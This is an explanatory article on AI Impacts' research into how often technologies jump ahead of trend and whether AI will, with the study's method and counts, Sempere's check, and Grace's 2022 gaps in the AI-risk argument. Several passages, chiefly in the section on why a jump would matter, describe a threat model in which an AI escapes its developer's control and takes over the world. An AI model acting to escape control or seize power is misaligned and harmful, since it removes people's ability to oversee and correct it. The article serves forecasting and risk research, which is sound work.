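# How AI safety researchers received AI Impacts' work on technological discontinuities and its 2022 counterarguments to AI existential risk

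## AI Impacts and the two questions it raised

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that tries to work out what advanced artificial intelligence will do to the world, and when. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, according to its wiki. It belongs to the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who think AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future. Between 2015 and 2022, the group published two bodies of work that were in tension with beliefs common in that network. One was a study of how often technologies have jumped ahead of their past trends, with a companion essay on whether AI would do the same. The other was a list by Grace of the weak points in the standard argument that advanced AI threatens human survival.

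AI Impacts' work on discontinuities and its counterarguments both grew out of questions the group had set itself. On its website, AI Impacts lists researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers as its intended readers, and its example questions include how rapid AI development will be near human level and whether human-level AI will pursue particular goals. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace described how the group breaks such large questions into ones a person can research. Whether AI will arrive abruptly depends partly on how often technology in general advances abruptly, and answering that requires looking at particular cases. Her staff therefore ended up checking whether Eli Whitney's cotton gin was really much better than earlier gins.

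Outside the AI safety community, AI Impacts is better known for its surveys of AI researchers. In a TIME profile of Grace, Pillay (2024) credited her with much of what is known about how people in the field see the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023.

AI Impacts' funding has come largely from within the community. An early grant came through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, which was distributing a donation from Elon Musk. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the group more than $450,000, Open Philanthropy more than $180,000 and Effective Altruism Funds $75,000. All three also funded much other work on AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosts AI Impacts.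 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the best-known proponents of the view that AI will improve very suddenly and kill everyone. Grace told Hear This Idea that her project is "pretty separate" from MIRI.

AI Impacts has since shrunk. Grace (2022) announced "a serious hiring round" in *Why work at AI Impacts?*, and in October 2023 the organisation's wiki page listed four full-time staff. Its website now lists all four among 18 past contributors, with Grace as the only researcher and two people in support. AI Impacts published nothing on its blog between mid-December 2024 and the end of October 2025, but it is still active. Its front page in 2026 leads with *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth survey in its series, and links to half a dozen newer blog posts. The survey team collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, a delay consistent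 with having only one researcher.

### Why a jump would matter

AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" to mean abrupt progress far above the past trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived. A large discontinuity equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. According to *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015), the researchers put the first bombs about 6,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per unit of weight.

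People worried about AI cared about jumps in progress mainly because a jump would change the balance of power. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, began by asking whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. If two developers are six months apart and progress is steady, the one behind will have in six months what the leader has today, and in the meantime rivals and governments can get something nearly as good. But if the leader's next system is worth thirty years of progress at the old rate, the others are now decades behind. Until they catch up, nobody can match the leader, or the leader's AI if it has escaped the leader's control. Grace thought a takeover was possible without such a jump, but less likely.

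Whether progress is gradual or sudden also affects how much time people have to correct mistakes. If it is gradual, systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones come first, and they misbehave in smaller ways that engineers can study and regulators can cite as evidence. After a jump, the first system able to do irreparable harm may also be the first of its kind, so existing safety methods will have been tested only on much weaker systems. AI Impacts wrote in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) that knowing whether to expect a jump would help show which research and interventions are best, and that the question was worth pursuing because people disagreed about it.

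A jump in AI progress is easy to confuse with a fast takeoff. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and people call it slow or fast depending on how long it takes. Steep but smooth progress could complete that passage in a year without a discontinuity. AI could also jump once, some way below human level, and then improve slowly. Arguments often link the two ideas because a large enough jump near human level would make takeoff fast, but evidence against jumps is weaker evidence against a fast takeoff.

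By 2018 insiders had been arguing about this for years, and Grace called the debate "disappointing in terms of anyone changing anyone else's mind." She said much of the evidence was in private conversations. AI Impacts hoped to supply something more solid in the form of a base rate, which is how often something happens in comparable cases and serves as a first guess for a new one. If few technologies show large jumps, one should start out thinking a jump in AI is unlikely, and AI Impacts described its aim as providing this baseline, to be updated on AI-specific evidence. How much to update became a large part of the later dispute, since someone who thinks intelligence is unlike ships or bridges can accept every number in the study and barely change their view of AI.

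### The basic case for AI risk

Grace's second question was whether the argument for existential risk holds up, setting aside the speed of progress. Her summary of that argument, which she calls the basic case, is roughly as follows. Superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, meaning they will try to bring about particular things in the world. Those goals will probably be bad by human standards. Systems that capable will be able to take control and achieve their goals, so the future will go very badly.

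She looked for problems at every step of the argument and found sixteen of what she called gaps, places where the argument lacks support that someone might still supply. The question about jumps is most relevant to the last step, because an AI that arrives decades ahead of everything else could take control more easily than one surrounded by near-equals.

She wrote the post to clarify the argument for AI risk, not to debunk it. She told Hear This Idea that more than ten years earlier, when she was looking for the most important problem to work on and leaned towards aid to poor countries, people worried about AI had told her to worry about AI instead. She had been trying to get their argument straight ever since. By the time of the interview she thought others had laid it out better than she had, above all the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*,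 but that there was still "more being disagreeable to be done". The post was partly a way to collect objections before she wrote reference pages on the subject for the group's wiki. She and Nathan Young wrote up arguments for AI risk there in 2024.

People often express how far they accept the basic case as p(doom), a half-joking name for the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because people differ on whether to include permanent loss of control as well as extinction, and on whether to count only this century or set no date. In the survey of December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers who answered a general question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. The mean is higher because a minority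 gave very high estimates. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied. The respondents had published at leading AI venues, and most do not work on existential risk.

### The sequence of publications

- 2 February 2015: AI Impacts publishes the first version of its page on discontinuous progress.
- September 2015: the group is offering $50 to $500 for each strong historical example of a jump. Hsu reports that it has two large ones so far, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors.
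- 24 February 2018: Grace publishes a collection of the reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI, none of which she finds very compelling. Christiano brings out his own essay on the question at about the same time.
- 12 April 2020: AI Impacts makes its last substantial update to the investigation, which by then covers 38 trends.
- 31 August 2022: the date on Grace's counterarguments to the basic case.
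- 14 October 2022: Grace posts the counterarguments to the community's forums.

### How the forums signal attention

Most of the public reaction to both works took place on three websites. LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The Alignment Forum is its sister site for technical work on making AI do what people intend. Only members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good and has put a great deal of its money and labour into AI risk.

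All three let registered readers vote a post up or down, weakly or strongly, and give more weight to voters who have collected many votes. The total, called karma, helps decide how long the post stays near the top of the front page. Because votes are weighted, a score of 200 doesn't mean that 200 people liked the post. The score doesn't measure agreement either, because readers also vote up posts they think are wrong but well argued, so a careful attack on the majority view can do very well. Since 2022, LessWrong has let readers mark agreement separately on comments, but a post there still gets one score. Scores from different years are also hard to compare, since the readership was much larger in 2022 than in 2018.

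A few LessWrong moderators curate a handful of posts each month, promoting them to all readers, including by email. They choose posts they think many people should read, which can include posts they disagree with.

LessWrong's annual review comes closer to measuring lasting value. Each winter, users revisit posts from the previous calendar year, nominate some, write assessments of them and vote again, with at least a few months of hindsight. But participants are a self-selected fraction of the readership, and they vote on whether a post has proved useful or important, not on whether it changed their forecasts. None of these signals reflect the views of people who never log in, including many staff of AI companies and most officials.

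### What "uptake" can mean

A claim that the community "took up" one of these works could mean any of four things, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

Reception could mean that people cited the work or that they answered it. Links and footnotes are easy to count, but a writer can cite a study for background without using anything in it. An answer would take up a particular step of the reasoning and explain why it fails or how to repair it. The 2022 counterarguments describe sixteen separate gaps in the case for AI existential risk, so even a good answer to two or three leaves the rest unaddressed.

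It could also mean that people remember correctly what the work contained. The trend study is easy to misremember. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps and warned that its counts could serve at most as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Someone who quotes those counts as the ordinary frequency misreports the study.

Finally, it could mean that somebody's estimate changed. This is the hardest to establish, because it requires a number or firm opinion from before the work appeared, another from after, and some reason to think the work made the difference. A change in a group's overall answer is not enough. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the survey question about extinction and disempowerment rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but nobody can tell from those two figures alone which argument or event, if any, was responsible.

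### A colleague's criticism

The founders of AI Impacts were always part of the AI safety community. Christiano went on to lead work on language model alignment at OpenAI. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." Daniel Kokotajlo, a past contributor, was later lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a very fast takeoff. Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on AI Impacts' blog in December 2022, barely two months after posting her counterarguments to the forums.

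Most of the people who read Grace's objections were colleagues who knew her, shared her vocabulary and had no reason to suspect her of wanting the subject to go away. They probably read her work more closely and kindly than they would have read a hostile outsider's. They may also have found the objections easier to set aside as a useful exercise by someone who was still worried. A warm reception for Grace is therefore poor evidence of how the same community treats critics who think the whole concern is mistaken.

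## What the study of 38 technology trends found

Several people worked on the study between 2015 and 2019, and at first they didn't all measure jumps in the same way. In 2019 they tried to make the measurements consistent across cases and described their procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some of the study's most striking numbers depend on choices in this procedure that another careful researcher might have made differently.

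### How the researchers measured a jump

AI Impacts first looked for technologies that might have advanced in a sudden jump by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a cash bounty, talking to people they knew, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden bends. By December 2019 they had about ninety suggestions, and had not started or not finished work on around fifty of them.

For each suggestion they took up, the researchers looked for something to measure. A new cotton gin, for example, might raise the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, cut the cost of cleaning it, or change how many workers get hurt. They favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find historical data. They skipped measures that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

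To determine the past trend at each data point, a researcher then looked at the history up to that date and chose either a straight line or an exponential curve, meaning growth by a steady percentage. The researchers leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases and didn't usually search for a better-fitting shape. They calculated the past rate as the average pace between the first and last points of the stretch they had chosen. If one point was surprisingly high, they kept the old trend, but after two in a row they switched to a faster one.

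With a past rate in hand, they could convert a jump into years:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − years since the last value

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800, a gain that would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years, just short of a large one. If the researcher had estimated the old rate at 1.9 units a year, the same invention would have counted as a large discontinuity.

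The formula subtracts the time that has passed, so catching up to the past trend doesn't count as a discontinuity. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

The last step was to judge whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Many historical trends are short, noisy or full of gaps, so it isn't surprising when a new point misses the best guess. Grace wrote in the blog post announcing the results that she made these judgments herself (Grace 2020).

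The George Washington Bridge passed this test. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, says the record span for a suspension bridge grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over a century at the old pace. Grace thought the growth in bridge spans was uneven throughout, but only this span looked to her clearly out of line with the others.

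### The counts

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. AI Impacts reports these totals:

| | All (10 years or more) | Large (100 years or more) | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Sixty-three events produced the 88 discontinuities, and just ten produced the 14 that were both large and robust. In order of date, the ten are:

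- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, about 2650 BC
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon that fired shells about 25 miles up, 1918
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, 1931
- nuclear weapons, 1945
- the intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957
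- a ceramic superconductor that works at over 90 kelvin, 1987

There are more discontinuities than events because one event can appear in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 14 discontinuities, since AI Impacts tracked three slightly different records for tall structures and all three were identical in the ancient world. Grace pointed out that anyone can define as many similar trends as they like, so the number of events is more meaningful than the number of discontinuities.

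The share of trends with discontinuities also depends on how finely one divides the trends. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a large robust discontinuity. But Grace's ten events fall in nine of the 21 areas, so counting by area gives 43 percent.

AI Impacts also calculated that large robust discontinuities accounted for an average of 14 percent of the progress in a trend, and 38 percent in trends that had at least one. The average trend had about one such discontinuity every thousand years. Large robust discontinuities made up 1.4 percent of new data points. All of these figures describe the same 14 discontinuities, so two people could quote different ones and leave opposite impressions.

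### Nuclear explosives

Nuclear weapons are among the biggest and clearest discontinuities in the study. The measure is how many kilograms of TNT match the explosive power of one kilogram of the explosive. Chemical explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years. In 1945, the Fat Man bomb reached about 4,500.

A rough calculation shows why the jump equals thousands of years of progress at the earlier pace. Going from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings, at a pace of one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more, which would need about 5,500 years at that pace. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the discontinuity at about 7,000 years. The researchers also tried a straight line, and an exponential curve that left out early gunpowder, and still got more than 3,000 years.

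Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, guessed that explosives could not have improved gradually from chemical to nuclear strength because no material falls between the two. Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical ones, and even the weakest nuclear source is about a thousand times stronger than the best chemical one.

AI Impacts concluded that nuclear weapons may not have improved explosive power per dollar at all, despite the jump in power per unit of weight. In 2014 dollars, building one more early bomb cost about $335 million and delivered the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. That is about $16,800 per ton, while a ton of TNT itself cost about $10,400. Spreading the whole cost of the wartime programme over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the figure to about $111,000 per ton. The comparison is loose because the TNT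 price covers only the explosive, not the rest of a finished bomb.

### The transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship, which took over a week. The first telegraph cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and it failed completely after six weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives the cable a discontinuity of 2,085 years. The replacement cable of 1866 was enough of an improvement to count as another discontinuity, of 1,335 years, because the researchers don't adopt a faster trend after a single surprising point.

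Those figures are for a message of 140 characters, a length the researchers say they chose "somewhat arbitrarily." The first cable carried only about six words an hour, and Grace calculated that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable was therefore a leap of two thousand years only for short messages, such as a brief diplomatic note.

AI Impacts expected such a narrow measure to show sudden jumps, because counting only messages that cross an ocean leaves out land telegraphs and other improvements over shorter distances. When the researchers instead measured how much information a technology could carry and how far, from 1840 to 2015, they found no discontinuity equal to even ten years of progress. In a note added in January 2023 to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), they acknowledged uncorrected errors in that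 case but thought the conclusion would still hold.

### The *Great Eastern*

The *Great Eastern*, designed by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat in 1858. It was a commercial failure. Its owners never filled the holds, and after years of losses they sold it to lay cable, including the telegraph cable of 1866.

The researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships, so they used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. They reasoned that the overall trend couldn't have been much steeper, because the biggest ship in the world three years earlier had been only slightly bigger than the biggest British warship. Warships had been growing by less than half a percent a year. At that pace, sixfold growth would take 416 years for cargo capacity and 407 for weight, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in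 ship size* (2019).

But the ship data fit a different curve better. When 1 divided by the cube of each record ship's capacity is plotted by year, the points fall along a nearly straight line that reaches zero around 1869. Capacity therefore follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Someone extrapolating this curve in 1858 would have expected ships of any size within eleven years. No ship that year could be more than eleven years ahead of the trend, and the *Great Eastern* was eleven years ahead. The same calculation for weight gives about 13 years.

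Neither curve is obviously right. The hyperbola fits the past better, but it can't have held for long, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years. The researchers use the exponential curve by default. Nuño Sempere studied the ship independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, but measured length instead and found a discontinuity of about 40 years.

Sempere had the same problem with the record time for travelling round the world. The trains and steam liners of 1870 were 740 years ahead of the trend if progress is measured in days saved, and 1,986 years ahead if each halving of the time counts as equal progress. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead by the first measure and 27.5 by the second. Nuclear weapons are thousands of years ahead on every curve AI Impacts tried, but for many other entries, whether there is a discontinuity at all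 depends on the curve.

### The two AI trends

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years in either.

One of the trends is the strength of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, measured in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. The ratings come from a Swedish association that plays thousands of games between programs on standard hardware. AI Impacts took the numbers from Wikipedia without verifying them and treated the trend as a straight line. The largest deviation *Historic trends in chess AI* records is a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate, which is noticeable only because the rest of the trend is so regular.

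The other is the error rate in the ImageNet contest, where programs compete to label photographs correctly. AlexNet, a neural network, did strikingly well in 2012, but Grace judged it only a few years ahead of the previous trend. That trend, however, consisted of two earlier years of results, the minimum the researchers require to measure a jump. Because the contests were a year apart, AlexNet would have needed to deliver eleven years of progress at once to reach the threshold.

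Grace wrote that two trends "isn't very many." The chess result is decent evidence that one well-measured AI skill improved smoothly for over thirty years, but the ImageNet result provides little evidence for or against smooth progress.

### Why the rates are a loose upper bound

Because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed prone to jumps, the 32 percent is at best an upper bound on how often a typical trend would show a large robust jump. Even that bound is uncertain, because the researchers may have missed some jumps. They covered many trends for only part of their history, and they left the period from 1493 to 1841 out of the message-speed trend because they had too little data. Measures of value for money are especially hard to reconstruct, so a jump in one could easily go unseen.

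The data are rough. AI Impacts expects many small mistakes to remain because it has already found and corrected so many. The main page, for example, dates the printing press to 1492, about forty years late. Grace thought more checking might change the list of robust events by one or two items and said she'd be surprised if it gained or lost more than three. She also suspected that her team had already spent too long resolving oddities in sixteenth-century cotton records.

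Several famous inventions were not clear departures from earlier trends, so people evidently remember them for other reasons. The researchers found that American syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data were doubtful, and two obscure earlier gins may have been bigger jumps. The price of books dropped sharply after the printing press, but it had dropped about as sharply not long before, perhaps because paper had replaced parchment.

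### Where the jumps turned up

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely each one tracks what the technology is for. A "product feature" is a quality that is good for a product to have but isn't its purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends of this kind had 73 of the 88 discontinuities, an average of 4.6 each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends measured roughly what a product is meant to do, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, and the researchers found no large discontinuities in them. They found no discontinuities at all in the three trends that came closest to measuring overall value.

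One plausible reason is that engineers can improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells to extraordinary heights, but they carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could not hit anything smaller than a city. Germany accepted these drawbacks in exchange for range because it wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggested that earlier engineers could perhaps have built such a gun but had no reason to. Still, the pattern partly reflects which trends people suggested, and features are easier to measure than value.

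Some jumps in a record happen when a steadily improving technology passes the threshold for entering it. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liner would average in 1909, but it couldn't set an Atlantic speed record because it couldn't cross the Atlantic. Planes got faster every year, and when one finally had the range in 1919, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thought someone following rockets could have predicted the even larger jump from the ballistic missile, because any unpowered projectile that flies that far has to be going extremely fast.

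Grace thought the most important pattern might be how the pace of progress changes after a jump. In 15 of the 38 trends the pace changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. If the link is real, people who see a jump should expect fast progress to continue. Grace called this a quick observation that she hadn't measured carefully.

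Part of the link probably comes from the method. If the measure that rises by 2 units a year starts rising by 20, a record set five years later will be 100 units higher. That is 50 years of progress at the old rate, so it counts as a discontinuity of 45 years. Progress has sped up without a sudden jump, but the researchers compare each new point with the old slope until they have seen two surprises in a row. Some of the 14 coincidences may well be single events counted twice, once as a discontinuity and once as a change in the rate of progress.

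### Whether jumps are rare

People often summarize the study as showing that discontinuities are rare. AI Impacts made a stronger claim in its 2018 *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which referred to an "extremely low base rate for all technologies." At that time, it had verified "around five examples" of jumps larger than about ten years of progress and knew of several other likely ones. The documented cases were nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes.

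Two years later, with most of the work done, Grace wrote that discontinuities, especially large ones, were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common." She gave two reasons. First, her team had received better suggestions and found jumps where it hadn't been looking for them. She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, because so many promising suggestions had turned out to be smooth. She now thought there were a few around and that the team's deliberate searches hadn't been very effective. Second, more systematic methods now picked up many discontinuities that don't look remarkable on a graph, though she was less sure how much those mattered.

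The totals rose with each version. In September 2015, AI Impacts had found two large discontinuities. A version of the main page from before the last big update listed 68 discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, 37 of them large, in 17 trends. By April 2020, the page listed 88, 39 of them large, in 20 trends. The wiki copy of the page, which AI Impacts (2015) last revised in March 2021, has the same figures.

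This growth doesn't by itself show that jumps are more frequent than the group believed in 2018. The researchers were examining more trends and had begun to record departures from very unclear trends. The closest match to the five early examples is probably the 15 events that Grace judged robust in 2020, ten of them large. The 2018 essay doesn't give the number of trends behind its five examples, so nobody can compare the two rates. At least one early case became weaker, because rocket cars no longer produce a ten-year jump if all land speed records belong on a single straight line.

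The study does undermine the word "extremely." One large robust jump per trend per thousand years sounds negligible partly because the average includes long stretches of history in which little changed. AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI will jump as it approaches human level, and the useful figure for that question is the share of progress that arrived in large robust jumps, which was 14 percent. Since the researchers chose trends prone to jumps, the share for technology in general is probably lower. A starting estimate somewhere below one in seven is still good reason to expect smooth progress, but not to dismiss a jump.

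### Sempere's check

When he studied the *Great Eastern*, Sempere warned that it was hard to learn anything about base rates from a ship somebody had recommended to him because it was surprising. He thought going through a Wikipedia list might work better. He did so in 2020 and reported the result in *a prior for technological discontinuities*.

He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology because he thought its editors hadn't been thinking about discontinuities when they compiled it. He judged each one mainly from its Wikipedia article, and decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He called the discontinuity "big" in 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24 percent.

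This gives a fairer sample than AI Impacts had, but the measurement is much looser. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) recorded a big discontinuity for aviation on the grounds that the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them. AI Impacts found a single jump of 19 years, in 1956, using airspeed records between 1903 and 1976. Sempere was describing the arrival of powered flight, while AI Impacts was measuring the speed of planes that already existed, so both could be right. Sempere also warned that someone as interested in discontinuities as he was might see too many.

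To compare his result with AI Impacts' 32 percent, he guessed that a third of his 12 big cases would prove large and robust on closer study. That makes 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to 10. He was unhappy with the comparison because he thought the robustness test excludes real jumps that are poorly recorded, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two projects had measured different stages of one process. Sempere had estimated what fraction of all technologies look like strong candidates for a jump, while AI Impacts had started with strong candidates and found what fraction had actually jumped. If that is right, multiplying the two fractions, 32 percent and 24 percent, gives about 8 percent, the same as Sempere's 4 in 50. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because his 32 percent was a guess and a "technology"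 on his list can be as broad as robotics or as narrow as condoms.

AI Impacts had also investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausible big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of the eight, all of them large and robust. Sempere replied that with only eight cases, a true rate of 32 percent would produce about three.

Sempere then tried to apply his figure to AI. He started from a 10 percent chance that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity and raised it to about 30 percent for AI. If AI does have one, he put the chance of it occurring in any given year at perhaps 2 percent. He said he hadn't done this "in a principled way" and that more thought might change the number substantially.

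## The case that AI progress will probably not jump

In February 2018, two years before it finished the trend study, AI Impacts published an essay on whether AI progress would jump. It first argued that a large jump is very unlikely for a technology one knows nothing about. It then went through eleven reasons to think AI might be an exception and found none of them convincing. If AI Impacts is right on both points, people should expect AI to improve smoothly even though nobody knows how human-level AI will work. People were just as ignorant about other technologies before they had them, and those mostly improved smoothly.

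The group treated its conclusion as provisional and listed findings that would change its mind about most of the reasons it discussed. Grace wrote in her announcement that she was probably missing things, because many people who had thought about the subject saw at least a substantial chance of a "local takeoff", in which one project races ahead of everyone else. She asked readers which arguments had persuaded them and said she would consider publishing short essays making the case for one.

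### What the low base rate covers

The base rate applies only to measures that people naturally care about and are trying to improve. AI Impacts left out first appearances, such as a new brand of scooter going from zero units to one. It also left out oddly specific measures and ones nobody is working on. For example, the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns might jump if one rich person took an interest, but we would learn nothing about technology from that. These exclusions make sense for AI because companies are trying hard to make it useful.

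The essay wasn't revised to reflect the change of mind that Grace (2020) announced in April 2020. In the wiki copy, last updated on 26 May 2020, AI Impacts still described the base rate as it had in 2018. The case still holds if the rate is higher, because large jumps would remain the exception. But several replies to particular arguments also rely on the low rate, and they get weaker as it rises.

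### Human evolution and brain size

One argument for a jump is that humans have become vastly more capable than chimpanzees since the two split only a few million years ago. If a modest change to an ape's brain could do that, a modest change to an AI system might do something similar. AI Impacts replied that natural selection favoured animals that prospered in the short term, rather than animals with the abilities humans have now. By that short-term standard, early humans may not have been much better than other apes. Humans may also owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to cleverer individual brains.

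Christiano made much the same reply in *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay he published on his blog on the day of Grace's announcement. He argued that a process tends to improve smoothly at whatever it is optimizing, but its performance on everything else can change abruptly. AI developers will be optimizing for usefulness, so usefulness should improve smoothly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, later illustrated the argument with a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive remembers, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because nobody had been trying to sell anything.

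Christiano's reply works as long as developers are selecting for the abilities that matter. A developer who trains a system to predict text may get other abilities as a side effect, and those could arrive as abruptly as human technology did. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called the reply influential and criticized it, but said that writing the critique had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A commenter in the discussion headed *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thought such changes had almost certainly existed, since humans evolved, and that the important question was whether human engineers would fail to find the equivalent changes to AI. The gradualist answer is that, with thousands of people looking, someone should find a simple and powerful change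 early, while the systems it improves are still weak.

A related argument is that human brains differ from those of other apes mainly in size, so more hardware might make AI disproportionately better. AI Impacts answered that if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI approached human level. This answer assumes that developers know how much additional hardware would help. If most of them doubted that much larger systems would be much better, the first to try one could make a large gain.

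The group said it would reconsider both arguments if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes at something evolution was plausibly selecting for, or if individual ability explained human success better than sharing knowledge did. It also wanted figures on how brain size relates to particular skills.

### Feedback loops

The intelligence explosion is probably the best-known reason to expect sudden progress. Technology has so far done little to improve the human brains that do the research. Once AI can do AI research, each improvement makes the next one easier. AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common and "very rarely move fast enough and far enough to become a dominant dynamic".

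This is the least convincing of the major replies. AI Impacts had begun counting jumps, but it didn't count feedback loops or give examples of ones that died out. It acknowledged that an intelligence explosion wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. The rarity of jumps in the trend study is therefore weak evidence of how often smooth acceleration gets out of control.

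Even a good count of feedback loops would leave open how strong this one is. Suppose an AI's ability is S, and it improves at the rate

dS/dt = c × S^k

where c is a constant and k measures how much present ability helps with further progress. If k is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If k is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If k is above 1, S reaches infinity at a finite date, which in practice means it keeps accelerating until something else runs short. Someone who learned that k is low for most feedback loops would still need to know whether it is above or below 1 for AI research. AI Impacts more or less accepted this, since it said a quantitative model of the variables in the loop could change its mind.

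Christiano's better reply was that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. AI should therefore start to speed up its own development while it is still fairly weak, and the effect should build from there. Sammy Martin made the same point in 2020, arguing that the loop would cause a jump only if self-improvement went suddenly from impossible to possible, and that the loop itself is no reason to expect that.

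Yudkowsky's objection appears in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an exchange in which he went through Christiano's essay section by section. He uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, essentially none will be left after 10,000 generations, but if the average is 1.001, there will be about 22 million. Yudkowsky agrees that the mediocre version comes before the great one, but thinks it may do so by only a month, or an hour. Christiano explains in reply why the loop needn't begin with a jump, but leaves open how quickly it would run.

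### One algorithm, many copies

Some people argue that intelligence might be simple enough for researchers to find most of it in one step. They point out that it evolved fairly quickly, and some suspect that the thinking needed to play the board game Go covers much of what other intellectual work requires. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps are still rare. To be persuaded, it wanted a strong reason to think intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The essay doesn't count simple inventions separately, so this reply is no stronger than the evidence from the overall base rate of jumps.

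It also considered the possibility that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind most recent AI, is already the simple algorithm. In that case, most of the remaining work is adding hardware, which would ordinarily bring steady progress.

Another argument for a jump is that software is easy to copy, so once developers have one human-level AI, they could soon be running a huge number of them. AI Impacts thought this "rests on a confusion". A new audio player can also spread to millions of computers, but it replaces a slightly worse one that was already there. Copying can make a jump bigger, but it can't start one. The group granted that human-level software appearing in 2018 would have spread very fast, but the software itself would already have been the jump.

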